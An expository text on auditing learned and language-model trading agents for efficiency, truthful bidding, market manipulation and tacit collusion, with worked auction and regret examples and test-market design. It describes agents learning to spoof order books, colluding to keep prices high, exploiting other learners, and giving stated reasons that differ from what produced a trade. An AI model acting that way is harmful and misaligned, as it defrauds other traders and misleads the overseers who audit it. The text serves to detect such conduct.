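# Auditing learned AI trading agents for efficiency, truthfulness, manipulation and collusion

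## Learned trading agents and the four properties an audit tests

A learned trading agent is a program trained to bid, set prices or trade. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. No programmer wrote that rule, so an audit has to find out what it does by testing. The audit tests four properties: efficiency (whether the market still allocates and prices well with the agent in it), truthfulness (whether the agent's bids reflect its real valuations), manipulation (whether it profits by misleading other traders) and collusion (whether it holds back from competing with its rivals).

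An audit can't test these properties by looking at the agent's profits. Manipulation and collusion both raise profits, so an agent with high returns may be doing either. Returns are also weak evidence of skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six large language models (LLMs) in 91 runs that replayed three periods of the US stock market. When two runs of the same model differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's random draws, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 period was 8.7 points. In the median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. The remainder, called alpha, was not statistically significant in any run.

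Careless data handling can also make a losing strategy look profitable. One rule in Wang's study bought after good earnings headlines and sold short after bad ones. It made 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when headlines and prices were matched only by calendar date, but lost 6.7 when the rule could use each headline only after its publication. A language model may also remember the test period. When Wang asked one model, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved in 2022, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. The correlation fell to 0.25 for dates after the end of its training data. Returns also don't show how a trade came about. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, checked 1,070 trading points from 13 models in China's stock market against reports, order requests and account states. They found at least one gap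 at 73% of these points, most often in the evidence behind the trade.

### Kinds of agent

A tabular Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of what the action will earn, now and later. After every move, the program shifts the cell part of the way towards the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best cell in the row for the next situation. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a cell at 10 that yields a profit of 2 and leads to a row whose best cell is 9 moves to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.95 × 9), or 10.055. The program often acts at random early in training, but hardly ever does later. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, note that most technical work on algorithmic collusion studies Q-learning. An auditor can read a tabular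 Q-learner's whole policy from its table, but no table can represent anything as rich as a real exchange.

Deep reinforcement learners replace the table with a neural network, which can handle many more inputs and generalise between similar situations. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one as a market maker, a trader that stands ready both to buy and to sell and profits from the difference in price. It places orders of varying size at several prices while limiting its inventory. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025), a review, found that reinforcement learning's gains over traditional methods were largest in market making. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies agents that sell off a large position in pieces. Deep networks are harder for an auditor to interpret, since their source code gives little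 information about their behaviour, according to Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*.

A prompted language model has had no special training in trading. Software around it puts prices, holdings and news into a text, requests orders from the model and passes the reply to a broker or a simulator. The trading policy therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the software together, and the model may contribute less than the rest. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who run two platforms for such agents, found in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that the customer's risk setting affected an agent's leverage (the size of its position relative to the money behind it), but market volatility did not. Median leverage was five in both calm and volatile markets. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*,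 add that these agents carry memory from one session to the next, may answer identical inputs differently, and can change when the vendor updates the model. An audit result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, as it was on the date of the test.

Developers can also train a language model further on trading rewards, as in *Trading-R1* (2025). *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) does this with small models. The model plays a group of eight market sessions that share the same random draws. The training program credits each order or price with the profits that followed it, and makes actions that beat the group's average more likely. The other traders may be copies of the model (self-play) or scripted rivals. An auditor needs to know which, because a policy that fits its training rivals may behave quite differently against new ones.

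### Four markets

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. Under the second-price rule, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, restates William Vickrey's 1961 argument that bidding below one's value can only lose profitable purchases, and bidding above it can only add unprofitable ones. A mechanism, meaning the rules that turn bids or orders into trades and payments, is strategy-proof if reporting one's true value is best whatever the others do. Yet in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), four language models, including GPT-4o, bid below their values on average. Under a first-price rule, the winner pays its own bid, so bidding one's true value earns nothing.

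Most stock exchanges use a limit order book, which is a queue of orders waiting to trade. A limit order has a set price and waits in the queue, while a market order trades immediately against the best waiting order. If the best offer to sell is 101 and the best offer to buy is 99, a buyer who places a market order pays 101, and the gap of 2 is called the spread. Traders can watch the queue and cancel their own waiting orders, so an order is also a signal to other traders, whether or not its owner intends to trade.

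In repeated price competition, the same sellers post prices each period, and customers divide between them. Hartline, Long and Zhang work through a case with two sellers whose unit costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and customers whose valuations of each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the sellers compete, they charge about 0.50 and 0.55. They would earn more in total at about 0.60 and 0.66. Dealers who quote to the same clients every day face much the same temptation to price above the competitive level.

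The Kyle market, a model Albert Kyle published in 1985, isolates trading on private information. Informed traders know what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the sum of all orders and sets the price from it. Informed traders can therefore hide their orders among the random ones, but the larger their orders, the more the price moves against them.

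### Best responses and regret

Numbers from Tran and Yu's version of the Kyle market illustrate the ideas behind the tests. Suppose two informed traders know that an asset is worth 1 more than the market expects, and the market maker raises the price by 0.47 for each unit of net orders. Noise averages out to zero. A trader's best response is the order that earns it the most given the other's order. If the other buys 0.53, the best response is to buy 0.80. If the other buys 0.71, the best response is also 0.71, so when both buy 0.71, neither gains by changing its own order alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, the usual benchmark for competition, in which each trader earns about 0.24. If both bought only 0.53, each would earn about 0.27, but either could then earn 0.30 by raising its order to 0.80, leaving the other with 0.20.

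Computing a best response takes knowledge of the market that auditors often lack. Regret needs less: it looks back over the rounds played and takes the rivals' actions as they were. Write uₜ(p) for the profit that price p would have brought in round t, pₜ for the price the agent charged, and T for the number of rounds. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned per round had it always played the best single fixed action:

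regret = max over p of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is how much more it would have earned had it consistently replaced each action it used by a better one. With σ standing for any such replacement rule:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

The two can disagree. Suppose an agent is a seller with no costs, and its rival always charges 8. In odd rounds there is one customer, who is willing to pay 4. In even rounds there are two, each willing to pay 8. They buy from the cheaper seller, or one from each if the prices are equal. The agent can tell the rounds apart and charges 4 in odd rounds and 8 in even rounds.

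| Round | Profit at price 4 | Profit at price 6 | Profit at price 8 | Agent's price | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 16 | | 24 |

No fixed price would have earned more than the agent's 24, so regret is zero. But each time the agent charged 8, it would have earned more at 6. Replacing every 8 with a 6 would have earned 32, so calibrated regret is 8 over the four rounds, or 2 per round. The agent shares the good rounds with its rival at a high price. This doesn't show up in ordinary regret because a fixed price of 6 would have lost the customers in the odd rounds. Hartline, Long and Zhang use a similar case to argue that regulators should test calibrated regret.

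### The four properties

A market is efficient when goods end up with the traders who value them most and prices reflect what traders know. Efficiency is a property of the whole market, so an audit measures it with the agent present and compares the result with the best attainable result or with the same market without the agent.

An agent is truthful when it reports its actual value through its bids. In a strategy-proof mechanism, any departure from the truth is a mistake. Under other rules, some shading is profitable, and the audit measures how much more the agent could gain by bidding differently.

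Manipulation means trading or placing orders to give others a false picture of supply, demand or price, and profiting from their reaction. An agent can learn to do this without being designed to. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, describes how an agent in training might discover that it can get its orders filled by placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them, a practice known as spoofing.

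Rivals collude when they restrain competition to share something like a monopolist's profit, and respond to any member that competes harder by making it unprofitable to do so. The collusion is tacit if they do this without agreement or communication.

Researchers disagree about how to define collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang treat a seller as non-collusive if it comes close to a best response to its market. An auditor can check that from one seller's data, but the test also fails sellers that are merely incompetent. Tran and Yu insist on testing how a seller responds to a defector. They trained two kinds of agent and paired each with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned the same profits, but a price cut led to a matching cut in only one pair.

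An agent can easily pass on one property and fail on another. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 10 and 6 but bid 7 and 3. The outcome is efficient because the item goes to the bidder who values it more, but neither bid is truthful and the seller collects 3 instead of 6. Suppose instead that the bidder with the lower value stays out because the other will return the favour next week, when their values are reversed, and would stop doing so if the first broke the arrangement. The winner truthfully bids 10 and the allocation is efficient, but the price is zero and the pair is colluding. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs that bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss, allocated goods nearly as well as people did. High efficiency may therefore be due more to the market's rules than to the agent.

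### What the auditor has access to

An auditor who has the agent's code, weights and training set-up can read its training objective, repeat the training with different seeds or rivals, and run every other test. Firms have reason to resist giving this access, since the code is intellectual property.

An auditor can test all four properties by running a copy of the agent in a sandbox, a closed replica of the market. The auditor can test truthfulness by giving the agent known values and comparing its bids with them, efficiency by measuring the market with and without the agent, and manipulation by looking for orders that are profitable only because of their effect on the price. To test for collusion, the auditor can use a forced deviation test, which makes one agent compete harder in a copy of the market and compares its rivals' behaviour with that in an unaltered copy. The sandboxed agent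 must have the same prompt, memory and surrounding software as the deployed one, but even then its answers may vary between runs. Without any intervention, Tran and Yu's paired copies gave identical answers in 94–98% of calls when they ran the model on their own machines, but in only 23–45% through OpenAI's interface. This variation makes the comparison noisier but doesn't bias it. Covering enough market conditions is a harder problem. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that misconduct can go undetected if it occurs only in conditions the tester never creates.

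An auditor who has only records cannot force an agent to deviate, but can still test its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently. The 2024 method of Hartline and colleagues requires the price posted in every round, the quantity sold and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose among its prices. If the algorithm sometimes tries other prices at random, the auditor can use the results to estimate what those prices would have earned. The 2025 version by Hartline and colleagues also works for algorithms that never try some prices, and assumes the highest regret compatible with the data. Both methods need a plausible range for the seller's cost, and if that range extends far above the true cost, a seller can overcharge and still pass. Tests of truthfulness have the same weakness, because an auditor who does not know how much the agent values what it is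 bidding on can learn little from its bids.

For language-model agents, the records must cover more than orders. Ren and colleagues list, among other items, time-stamped inputs, the model version, the contents of memory, the authorisation behind each order and the broker's statements. They also list the agent's explanation, but as a claim to test, because stated reasons can differ from what produced the trade. None of the studies they surveyed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

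### Where such agents trade in 2026

Retail brokers were the first to connect AI agents to live client accounts. *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten brokers and platform vendors did so in the first half of the year. eToro lets customers' agents trade inside sub-accounts with a capped budget, and an agent from ThinkMarkets can place trades but cannot access client funds. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the end of September the American broker began offering agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. By the company's count, over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (PYMNTS, 2026) says that customers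 approve each order by default but can let the agent act alone from a separate account. Cryptocurrency markets have gone further. On one of the platforms that Barton and colleagues run, 3,505 agents traded their users' real money for 21 days in February and March, with a volume of about $20 million.

In wholesale markets, by contrast, FMSB reported in February that banks and trading firms mostly embed AI as modules in larger systems, to forecast prices and volumes or recommend a trading venue. Reinforcement learning is used closer to the market, to execute orders and adjust the prices that clients see. Human traders supervise these systems, and the limits on price and order size are separate from the AI. As far as FMSB understood, generative AI was not trading directly at all. Its evidence comes from conversations with its own members, who have an interest in appearing well controlled, but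 a later press report, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), found a similar view among institutional traders in November.

A retail trading agent is usually a prompted language model that controls a small account on its own. A wholesale firm's agent is more likely to be a reinforcement learner constrained by hard limits, and the auditor must decide whether to test the learner alone or the whole system. The results can differ because a limit may block an order that would show what the policy has learned.

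## Why predictions for rational bidders fail for learned ones

Auction theory describes bidders who know the rules, have correct beliefs about how many rivals they face and what values those rivals are likely to hold, and respond optimally to one another's strategies. If learned agents behaved like this, an auditor could calculate the right bids in advance and compare the agents' bids with them.

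One prediction from these assumptions is that a first-price and a second-price auction bring the seller the same revenue on average, a result called revenue equivalence. It holds if bidders care only about expected profit, their values are independent draws from the same distribution, and the bidder with the highest value wins.

### Revenue equivalence for two bidders

Suppose two bidders each have a private value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In a second-price auction both bid their values, and the winner pays the seller the lower of the two, which averages 1/3.

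In a first-price auction, suppose the rival bids half its value. Its bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v expects a profit of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore a best response to a rival that does the same, and two such bidders are in equilibrium. The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the winner pays half of it, so the seller's revenue again averages 1/3. The two formats give the seller equal revenue only on average. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, the seller gets 0.40 under the first-price rule and 0.30 under the second-price rule.

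The calculation requires knowing the distribution of rivals' values and the number of rivals. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, point out that programs bidding for online advertising space know neither, so they have to learn a strategy while bidding. Many also maximise return on investment (profit divided by the price paid) rather than profit. Revenue equivalence then fails even in equilibrium, because truthful bidding remains best in the second-price auction but bidders bid less in the first-price auction. With two such bidders and a minimum price of 0.05, the paper's formula gives an equilibrium bid of 0.25 for a bidder with value 1, where a profit maximiser would bid 0.50. Even when only one of the two bidders maximised return on investment, switching from second-price to first-price cut revenue by 30%. An auditor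 should therefore find out what an agent maximises before treating its low bids as a fault.

### Q-learners in the two formats

Learned agents can miss the prediction even when they do maximise profit. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let two Q-learners bid against each other for a million auctions, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The item was always worth 1 to both learners, which could bid 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Each learner kept one estimate per bid and no other record of past play. Rational bidders would bid 0.95 in either format, because anyone who bid much less would lose to a slightly higher bid. (In the first-price auction a tie at 0.90 is also an equilibrium, since a sure win at 0.95 earns no more than half a chance of winning at 0.90.)

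The second-price learners settled on bids of 0.95, while the first-price learners settled on much lower bids that varied from run to run and brought the seller 0.24 on average.

The difference comes from what a learner discovers when it tries a higher bid. Suppose both are bidding 0.20, so that each wins half the time and expects 0.40 per auction. If one of them raises its bid and the other stays put, it earns the following:

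| New bid | Profit, first-price | Profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Under the second-price rule, every bid above the rival's earns the same profit, so a learner that has jumped to 0.95 gains nothing by lowering its bid. The rival can win again only by matching it, so both end up at 0.95, the highest bid. Under the first-price rule, the best move is to raise the bid one step, from 0.20 to 0.25. The rival starts losing, tries other bids and may settle on 0.25 as well. If it does, each learner earns 0.375 on average, less than the 0.40 it earned when both bid 0.20. Its estimate for 0.20 may still be high, because a Q-learner updates only the bid it has just used, so both may drift back down. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the learners keep experimenting for 100 million auctions, the first-price pair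 kept moving among several low bids.

They also tested other explanations. The learners still competed when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, as long as the price was close to the losing bid. Truthful bidding is no longer best whatever the rival does under that rule, so the competition in second-price auctions can't be explained by that advantage alone. Fewer upward moves are profitable in a first-price auction, but restricting the learners' experiments to neighbouring bids removed most of that difference and hardly changed the results. A second-price pair that started at 0.40 climbed back to the top, given enough experimentation, while the first-price pair stayed low. This suggests that the second-price learners were not merely failing to discover low bids. Finally, an artificial push towards lower bids produced low bids in both formats. This fits the one-step explanation, but is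 weaker evidence than the other tests because the push had to be added by hand.

In 500 simulations of first-price auctions, telling the losing bidder the winning bid raised bids almost to the competitive level. A learner that knows the rival's bid can work out what each of its own bids would have earned and update all its estimates at once. If the rival bid 0.25, for example, a bid of 0.20 would have earned nothing, so the learner lowers its estimate for 0.20 and no longer has a reason to return to it. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price rule. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the change could backfire, because learners that remember recent bids could use the information to coordinate.

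With a third bidder, bids stayed low only when the learners gave more weight to future profit. The learners could not recognise a defection and punish it, so their low bids aren't collusion under a definition that requires enforcement, though the seller loses just as much either way.

### How far the result depends on the algorithm

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low first-price bids and then varied the learners, running each version 100 times for 500,000 auctions. The original learners started with an estimate of 100 for every bid, more than any bid could earn even over an endless future, so they tried every bid early on. When the estimates started at zero and experimentation continued at a fixed rate, the same kind of learner reached equilibrium. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids closer to equilibrium, as did giving the two learners different settings.

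The rival's algorithm also affected the outcome. Exp3 is a learning algorithm that shifts probability towards bids that have earned more, correcting for how rarely it has tried each one. Two Exp3 learners quickly reached equilibrium, and a Q-learner facing an Exp3 learner reached it more slowly. In a harder test with three bidders whose values changed between auctions, Exp3 learners were again bidding as theory predicts after ten million auctions.

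Bichler and colleagues conclude that algorithmic collusion in these auctions is the exception, but in their own results two copies of UCB1, an algorithm that favours bids it has tried least, also bid well below equilibrium, as did a few mixed pairs. Identical learners also deserve more weight than the paper gives them, because competing firms may buy their agents from the same vendor. An auditor should test an agent against copies of itself and against different algorithms, and record the starting estimates and the discount factor along with the result.

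### Learners that a rival can exploit

A seller who knows how a buyer learns can do better by changing the terms over time than by following fixed rules. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies buyers that use mean-based algorithms, which favour the actions with the highest total payoff so far. Let T be the number of rounds and γ a small number that shrinks towards zero as T grows. An algorithm is mean-based if, whenever one action's total past payoff trails another's by more than γT, the algorithm chooses the trailing action with probability at most γ. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including common versions of Exp3.

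Suppose the seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The buyer's value is 0.25 in half the rounds, 0.50 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, and the buyer learns separately for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller about 300 in total. Now suppose the seller instead lets the buyer choose between bidding 0, which gets nothing, and bidding 1, which always gets the item. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the last 600.

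| Buyer's value | Buys until round | Pays in total | Profit in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 800 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1,200 | 150 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 150 | 150 |

When its value is 0.50, the buyer gains 0.50 on each free item and then loses 0.50 on each later purchase. Its running total for bidding 1 stays above zero until the last round, so it keeps paying 1 for an item worth 0.50. When its value is 0.25, the running total reaches zero at round 800 and the buyer stops. The seller collects 400, a third more than the best fixed price would earn.

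The buyer's regret is nevertheless zero, because no fixed bid would have earned it more at any of the three values. Even calibrated regret, calculated separately for each value, is zero. The buyer's mistake appears only in a comparison of its behaviour across values. If it had copied its low-value behaviour when its value was 0.50, and stopped at round 800, it would have made a profit of 50 on those items. As a defence, Braverman and colleagues construct a learner that also avoids regret about not having acted as if its value were lower, and prove that no seller can earn appreciably more from it than by charging the best fixed price.

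A more elaborate version of the scheme captures nearly the full value of the items, which is 600 in this example, from an ordinary mean-based buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends that result to several buyers. The scheme depends on the buyer sometimes bidding above its value. If the buyer never does, the seller can still earn 350 in the example by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it later.

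The weakness also appears outside auctions. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give a game in which the learner chooses among Left, Mid and Right and its opponent chooses between Top and Bottom. Mid gives the learner −1 against Top and 1 against Bottom, while Right always gives it 0. The opponent plays Top for the first half of the game, during which Left is slightly the best choice, and then switches to Bottom. Mid is now the learner's best response, but the learner avoids it until almost the end because Mid did badly in the first half. The learner plays Right instead, which gives the opponent 2 per round. The opponent averages 1 per round over the whole game, but it could have averaged only 0 if it had announced a strategy in advance and let the learner respond.

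Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't beat that second figure in the long run if the learner's calibrated regret per round shrinks to zero. The guarantee doesn't protect the buyer in the previous example because it covers only games without private values. An auditor can check for this weakness by pairing the agent with a counterparty that offers good terms for a long time and then bad ones, and measuring how long the agent keeps accepting the bad ones.

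### Misreporting to one's own agent

In a second-price auction, a bidder can't gain by misstating its value to the auctioneer. But many people will bid through agents, and *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that a user can gain by misstating their value to the agent. In the paper's model, two users each enter a value, and their agents then bid in a long series of second-price auctions. The agents use multiplicative weights, an algorithm that starts with equal weights on all bids and, after each auction, increases the weights of bids that would have earned a high payoff.

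When the two agents' values are 1 and 0.5, theory predicts a price of 0.5, but in the simulation the price averaged about 0.27. The stronger agent soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time, after which the weaker agent earned nothing whatever it bid. The weaker agent therefore had no feedback to push its bids towards its true value, and they remained spread between 0 and 0.5. These bids set the price, so the winner paid less than predicted.

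Now suppose the first user's value is really 0.4. If the user reports 0.4, the agent loses almost every auction and earns almost nothing. If the user reports 1, the agent wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, and the user gains about 0.13 each time. The item also goes to the wrong bidder, since the other user values it at 0.5. So a strategy-proof mechanism doesn't guarantee that users will report their values truthfully to their agents, and an auditor who tests only how the agent responds to the value it receives will miss the problem. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) adds that if agents can also pay one another outside the auction, the seller's revenue may fall to zero.

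For first-price auctions, by contrast, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents settle into a stable pattern of bids, the one with the higher value wins and pays about the lower value. Users then have nothing to gain from misreporting. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite ranking of the two formats, so neither is safer for learned agents in general. The two studies use different algorithms, and one gives the bidders equal values while the other mostly gives them unequal ones.

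### When learners do reach equilibrium

There is good evidence that, in particular cases, these failures come from crude algorithms and better learners converge to equilibrium. But the proofs of convergence rely on conditions that an auditor has to check.

Low regret does not guarantee competitive bidding. If every bidder's regret per round approaches zero, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no bidder would gain by switching to one fixed bid. In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, two bidders with value 1 in repeated first-price auctions always bid the same amount as each other: 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each a quarter of the time. Each earns about 0.27 per auction, and no fixed bid would earn more. Yet the seller receives only 0.46 on average, where competition would bring in almost 1. Calibrated regret can detect this pattern. If one bidder had added a cent to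 each of its bids, it would have won every time and earned about 0.53, so its calibrated regret is about 0.26 per auction.

Bidders with low calibrated regret do bring the first-price auction close to the competitive outcome. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) proves that the seller's average revenue approaches the second-highest value, less a small amount due to the gaps between permitted bids. The proof assumes that bidders' values stay fixed. The number of rounds it shows to be sufficient grows as k⁵/ε², where k is the number of steps between the lowest and highest bid and ε is the permitted error. With whole-cent bids from 0 to 100 cents, k⁵ is ten billion. Learners needed fewer rounds in the paper's experiments, but an agent that trades a few times a day may never come near the number of rounds the guarantee requires.

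Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that mean-based learners with fixed values converge, but it requires at least two bidders to share the highest value. The proof therefore doesn't cover markets where only one bidder has the highest value.

Gradient learners, which adjust each bid slightly in the direction that raises expected profit, are harder to analyse. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that such learners may cycle or behave chaotically in games generally, and that first-price auctions satisfy neither of the conditions that convergence proofs usually rely on. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues nevertheless find in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) that gradient learning rules out many of the outcomes that low regret allows. In many of the auctions they examined, the remaining outcomes approached the equilibrium as the gaps between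 permitted bids shrank. They say a full theory is still to come.

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, go further for one case. They prove that gradient learners in a first-price auction reach equilibrium from any continuous starting strategy in which bids never fall as values rise, and lie between zero and the bidder's value. For two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each learning step changes the bid in proportion to

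−v + (v − bid) / slope

where the slope is how much the bid rises per unit of value. The first term is the cost of paying more when winning, and the second is the benefit of winning more often. If both bid 0.8v, the expression is −0.75v and bids fall. If both bid 0.3v, it is about +1.33v and bids rise. At v/2 it is zero, which is the equilibrium worked out above. But the proof covers only symmetric self-play, in which all bidders share one strategy and make the same update. It leaves open what happens when agents start from different strategies, learn at different speeds or see different data, as competing firms' agents would.

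These proofs do not cover a Q-learner or a prompted language model, either of which may bid below its value even where truthful bidding is best. They also do not apply to an agent whose owner stopped its training early, because it keeps whatever policy it had at that point.

### Choosing a benchmark

An auditor can compare an agent's behavior with the equilibrium, check whether its regret is low, or measure what its policy does and use that as the prediction.

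Equilibrium gives a definite competitive price, which any collusion index needs as its zero point. It is the natural benchmark when the auditor knows the values, the rules and each bidder's objective, as in a test market. When no formula gives the equilibrium, a computer can often find an approximate one. Bichler and colleagues did this for display advertising and checked their answer by calculating each bidder's deviation gain. In most of their markets, a best response would have improved a bidder's result by no more than about 0.1%. But learned agents may never reach equilibrium.

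Low regret is the practical benchmark for an auditor who has only records, and it appeals to regulators who want learning rules that exclude collusion. Calibrated regret is the better version, but it takes the other side's behaviour as given, so an auditor using it can miss a seller who sets out to exploit the learner.

Of these approaches, only measuring the policy itself shows what a particular agent does, and with a language model it may be the only way to get a usable prediction. The results cover only the rivals and conditions tested. The same Q-learner that bids low against a copy of itself bids close to equilibrium against Exp3, so testing against a single opponent isn't enough. The auditor also needs a benchmark, because an average bid of 0.25 is neither good nor bad on its own.

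For most audits it makes sense to predict outcomes from the measured policy, then use the competitive benchmark and the learners' regret to interpret it. Suppose two first-price learners with value 1 both keep bidding 0.25. The seller should expect revenue of 0.25, against a competitive level of about 0.95. Each learner earns 0.375 per auction but could earn 0.70 by bidding 0.30, so its regret is 0.325. The auditor must then find out whether each learner has failed to learn or is keeping its bid low because its rival would respond to a higher one.

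## Building a test market and choosing the other traders

To measure a policy, an auditor needs a market to run the agent in and other traders for it to meet. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose a market model that permits the behaviour under test. An agent can't spoof where there is no visible queue of orders.
2. Set the benchmarks, such as the competitive profit and the cartel profit, before running the agent.
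3. Choose the other traders.
4. Fix the random seeds, so that two versions of the test face the same luck.
5. Decide how many runs the test needs.
6. Save the state of the market at intervals, so that it can be copied and rerun with one change.

The choice of market limits what the audit can conclude.

| Test market | Response to the agent's orders | Exact benchmarks | Can support | Cannot support |
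|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised model | Follows a formula | Yes | Whether the agent reaches the competitive outcome | How much it would gain or cost on a real exchange |
| Replay of recorded orders | None | No | Trading costs of small orders | Findings on manipulation or collusion |
| Order book with simulated traders | Depends on those traders' policies | No | Tactics that use the queue; comparisons with and without the agent | Exact distance from equilibrium |
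| Order book generated by a neural network | Learned from real data | No | Realistic background trading | So far, the size and duration of price effects |

### Stylised markets

A stylised market leaves out most of a real exchange so that an auditor can calculate its benchmarks. In the earlier example from Tran and Yu's Kyle market, each unit of net orders raises the price by λ = 0.47. With I informed traders, each one's competitive order is 1/((I + 1)λ), and a cartel's orders add up to 1/(2λ). Two traders would therefore order 0.71 each if they competed and 0.53 each if they colluded. With a third trader and the same λ, the competitive order also falls to 0.53, so an auditor who counted only two of the three traders would mistake competition for collusion.

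Problems with known solutions also help to test the software. In *ABIDES-MARL*, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) first trained one agent to buy 1,000 units over 20 periods in a market with a fixed price response. The learned schedule closely matched the exact solution, so they could rule out a basic training failure when agents later behaved oddly in a harder market.

The Kyle market has no order queue or inventories, so it can't show spoofing or the risks of holding stock. Simplifications also change who loses money. Because Tran and Yu mostly held the market maker's price rule fixed, a trading cartel in their market would profit at the expense of the market maker rather than the noise traders.

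### Order-book simulators

The best-known order-book simulator is *ABIDES* (Byrd and Hybinette, 2019). Its messages are modelled on Nasdaq's, each pair of participants has its own communication delay, and it can run tens of thousands of trading agents. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later simulators MAXE and JAX-LOB handle orders faster than ABIDES, while its own simulator adds multiple assets, opening auctions and rules that carry over from one day to the next.

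ABIDES processes events one at a time. If several learning agents each interrupt the simulation separately, one may see the effect of another's order before choosing its own, although they are supposed to act simultaneously. Cheridito and colleagues solved this by pausing the whole market and collecting every learner's observations before any of them acted. An auditor should check for such leaks, because an agent can learn to profit from information that no real trader would have.

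No formula gives the equilibrium of a realistic order book, so Cheridito and colleagues tested their simulator on a version of the Kyle market, with one informed trader, 20 market makers and an opening price 30% too high or too low. When they restricted the agents to linear rules, such as ordering in proportion to the mispricing, half the pricing error disappeared within 2.4 to 3.6 periods, matching the gradual correction that theory predicts. When neural networks could choose any order or quote, the results no longer matched the theory. With the order book hidden, the informed trader drove the price towards the bottom of a range imposed only to keep the simulation numerically stable, whether the price had started too high or too low.

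Training can converge without reaching an equilibrium. The learning algorithm makes small changes to the current policy, so it can miss a very different strategy that would earn more. It can also miss an improvement that matters only in situations the agents rarely reach.

### Checking a simulator against real markets

Replaying recorded orders guarantees realistic data, but the recorded traders can't react to the agent. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) fills its algorithm's orders as if they added to the day's volume and displaced no other traders. The paper describes this assumption as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%.

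Simulated traders can react, but someone has to set their parameters. Calibration means searching for the parameters θ that make the simulator's output resemble the market's:

θ* = the θ that minimises D(Φ(simulated data), Φ(real data))

Here Φ reduces the data to features such as spreads and order volumes, and D measures the distance between the two sets of features. Each candidate θ needs a full simulation. Zhong and colleagues estimate from published runtimes that one standard method takes about 155 hours on a 40-core machine to fit one day of data for one asset. According to *Towards Calibrating Financial Market Simulators with High-frequency Data* (2025), earlier methods could fit only low-frequency data.

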